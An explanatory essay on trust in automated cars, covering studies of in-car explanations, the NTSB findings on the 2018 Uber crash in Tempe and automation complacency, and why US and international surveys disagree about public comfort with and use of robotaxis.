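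In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people videos of simulated drives with three kinds of explanation: correct, wrong about the reason for the car's action, and wrong about both the action and the reason. People had less confidence in the car's driving ability when its explanations contained errors, although the driving was faultless and the same in every condition. Kaufman's thesis, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), reports that the ratings fell further as the errors grew.

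It can be reasonable to lose confidence in a car that gives wrong explanations. If it announces that it is slowing for a lorry when a child is crossing, it may have mistaken the child for a lorry. But if a separate program writes the explanations, its mistakes reveal little about the driving. The experiment did not test the more dangerous combination, a car that drives badly but explains itself well. It also had no version without explanations, so it cannot show whether correct explanations raise trust.

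Research on other AI systems suggests that explanations can lead people to trust a system more than they should. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a review, describes a study in which people treated the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence. When the AI was wrong, participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) raises a similar concern that, after a driving failure, a good conversation with the car could restore passengers' acceptance before its driving has improved.

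Drivers can also receive information before the drive. In one of Kraus's experiments, some drivers learned why malfunctions might occur and how the car would respond. Their trust did not dip after a malfunction, while other drivers' trust did. They may have already allowed for malfunctions, in which case their trust was better calibrated from the start, or the information may have reassured them too much. Comparing how quickly the two groups reacted to a second malfunction would help to decide between these explanations.

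### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last few seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

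| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 seconds | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 seconds | The system detected the woman but classified her as a vehicle, and later as an unknown object and a cyclist |
| 1.2 seconds | The system determined that a collision was imminent, but its design ruled out emergency braking and left the response to the operator |
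| About 1 second | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator began to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit the woman. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It described long periods of distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency".

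The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one and rarely checked the recordings from the camera pointed at the operator. It had also disabled the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking while its own system was driving. Other contributing factors were the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

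In *Death By Uber 4*, Green objects to naming the operator as the probable cause of the crash. He argues that a loss of vigilance was inevitable after 72 routine trips around the test route, and that calling it complacency blames the operator's state of mind. Green is right that lapses of attention are predictable in this kind of work and that Uber's design had no good backup for them, but streaming a television show was not inevitable. Nobody measured the operator's trust, so she may have been bored rather than convinced that the car was safe.

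The crash also shows why supervision may add less protection as a car improves. Suppose a car mishandles one hazard in 1,000 and its supervisor misses a tenth of those mistakes, so one hazard in 10,000 gets past both. If engineers make the car ten times as reliable and the supervisor stays equally alert, one hazard in 100,000 will get past both. But if the supervisor has so little to do that they miss half of the car's mistakes, one hazard in 20,000 will get past both, and the combination will be only twice as safe as before.

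Drivers of ordinary cars can also rely too much on automation. NTSB (2026) concluded that overreliance contributed to two fatal crashes in 2024, in which Fords in a hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles and three people died. Shepardson reports that neither Ford driver tried to brake. The NTSB found that alcohol and probably a phone also contributed to one of the crashes. It also found that the cars' driver-monitoring systems did not deal effectively with distraction. The simulated car in Nkusi's study had a gaze monitor based on current European standards, and three of the 45 drivers still hit the barrier.

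### Does riding in a driverless car make people trust it?

Some drivers trust automation too much, but most Americans are wary of driverless cars. In February 2026, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults, and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in one. Among the 5% who had already ridden in one, 40% said they would be extremely or very comfortable, compared with 5% of those who had not.

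People who are already comfortable with automated cars are more likely to book a ride, which could explain the whole difference in comfort between riders and non-riders. By Pew's figures, 1,000 adults would include about 50 riders, 20 of them very comfortable, and 950 non-riders, about 48 of them very comfortable. If riding changed nobody's mind, then 20 of the 68 very comfortable people (29%) chose to ride, compared with 30 of the 932 others (3%). Very comfortable people would have to be about nine times as likely to ride. That is a big difference, but it is plausible, especially if people who live near robotaxi services were more comfortable with the technology to begin with.

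A survey by Cox Automotive, a car-industry services company, offers better evidence that riding in automated vehicles changes people's opinion of them. According to Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds*, 83% of riders said their view of the vehicles had improved after a ride. But these people had chosen to ride, and they had to remember their earlier opinions. A stronger test would be to offer free rides by lottery and later compare the opinions of all the winners, including those who never rode, with the opinions of those who lost.

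Even if riding increases trust, it may not make that trust better matched to how safe the car is. One smooth ride can show a passenger how gently the car brakes, but it gives almost no evidence about the risk of a serious crash. At the human injury-crash rate that Waymo uses as its benchmark, about one in 53,000 five-mile trips would end in such a crash. Even after a hundred rides, a passenger could not tell a safe car from one ten times as dangerous.

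### Why do surveys disagree about how many people have ridden?

Scripps News reports that 18% of Americans in Cox's 2026 survey had used a robotaxi, more than three times Pew's 5%. If people understood the questions correctly, the difference in wording is unlikely to explain the gap. Pew asked about driverless cars, which include robotaxis, so its figure should be at least as high as Cox's. Some of Cox's respondents may have counted a ride in a car with a human supervisor or confused robotaxis with ordinary taxis booked through an app.

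Timing could explain part of the gap if Cox ran its survey later in the year, when more cities had robotaxis. But going from Pew's 5% to Cox's 18% would require roughly 35 million new riders within months. Batur and Pendyala describe a survey of 8,567 US adults from February and March 2026 in which about 7% had taken a ride, which is much closer to Pew's figure.

Sampling is therefore a more likely cause. Pew uses a panel recruited to represent all US adults, but neither Scripps News nor Marketplace reports how Cox found its respondents. A sample with too many city dwellers or technology enthusiasts would include too many riders. Careless answers can also inflate the figure for a rare experience, but about 29% of Cox's respondents would have had to answer yes or no at random for that to be the only cause.

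Cox also found that 55% of Americans were open to using robotaxis. This is easier to reconcile with Pew's finding that 71% would be uncomfortable, because people can be willing to try something that makes them nervous.

### When a question about comfort picks up worries about jobs

Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* reports a survey by the polling company YouGov in eight countries. These are the shares of people who would feel very or fairly comfortable, or uncomfortable, riding in a self-driving car:

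| Country | Comfortable | Uncomfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 43% | 44% |
| Poland | 39% | 41% |
| United States | 31% | 63% |
| Spain | 30% | 61% |
| Italy | 28% | 61% |
| France | 26% | 64% |
| Germany | 26% | 65% |
| Britain | 20% | 73% |

Something besides beliefs about safety may help explain these differences. Italians tended to think that human drivers would always be safer, while Britons tended to expect driverless cars to become safer than human drivers one day. Yet more Italians than Britons would be comfortable in a driverless car now. This evidence is weak, because the safety question was about the future while the comfort question was about the present, and people in different countries may use the answer options differently.

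Concern about jobs may be one reason people avoid driverless cars. More than 60% of Britons expected driverless vehicles to harm employment. In a separate poll of 1,000 Britons, YouGov found that 79% had little or no trust in driverless taxis and 85% would choose a human driver if the price and convenience were the same. Someone could make that choice because they fear a crash, want to support taxi drivers or want someone to talk to.

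UC San Diego's *Americans Don't Just Fear Driverless Cars Will Crash* describes a study of 4,631 US adults' answers to an earlier Pew survey. About 85% expected driverless cars to cost jobs, 46% expected them to widen the income gap, and 62% would probably or definitely not want to ride in one, according to KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles*. The survey dates from late 2021, according to HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026), so the percentages may have changed.

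Groups with more education and higher incomes were more likely to expect job losses and greater inequality, but they were also more willing to use driverless cars. These worries therefore do not simply make people refuse to ride. The study is good evidence that people consider economic effects when they judge driverless cars, but it does not show how much of their reluctance comes from these worries.

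Surveys could separate concerns about safety from concerns about jobs by asking people how many injury crashes they expect in a million miles, and then whether they would ride if no driver lost a job as a result. Researchers could compare the first answer with robotaxi crash rates, which are well below human rates on the roads where Waymo operates. A taxi driver who knows those rates may still refuse to ride without distrusting the car. Someone who demands a high standard of safety may also refuse, even if they judge the cars' actual safety correctly. In Cox's survey, 64% of people who had never used a robotaxi wanted automated cars to be "significantly safer" than human drivers.
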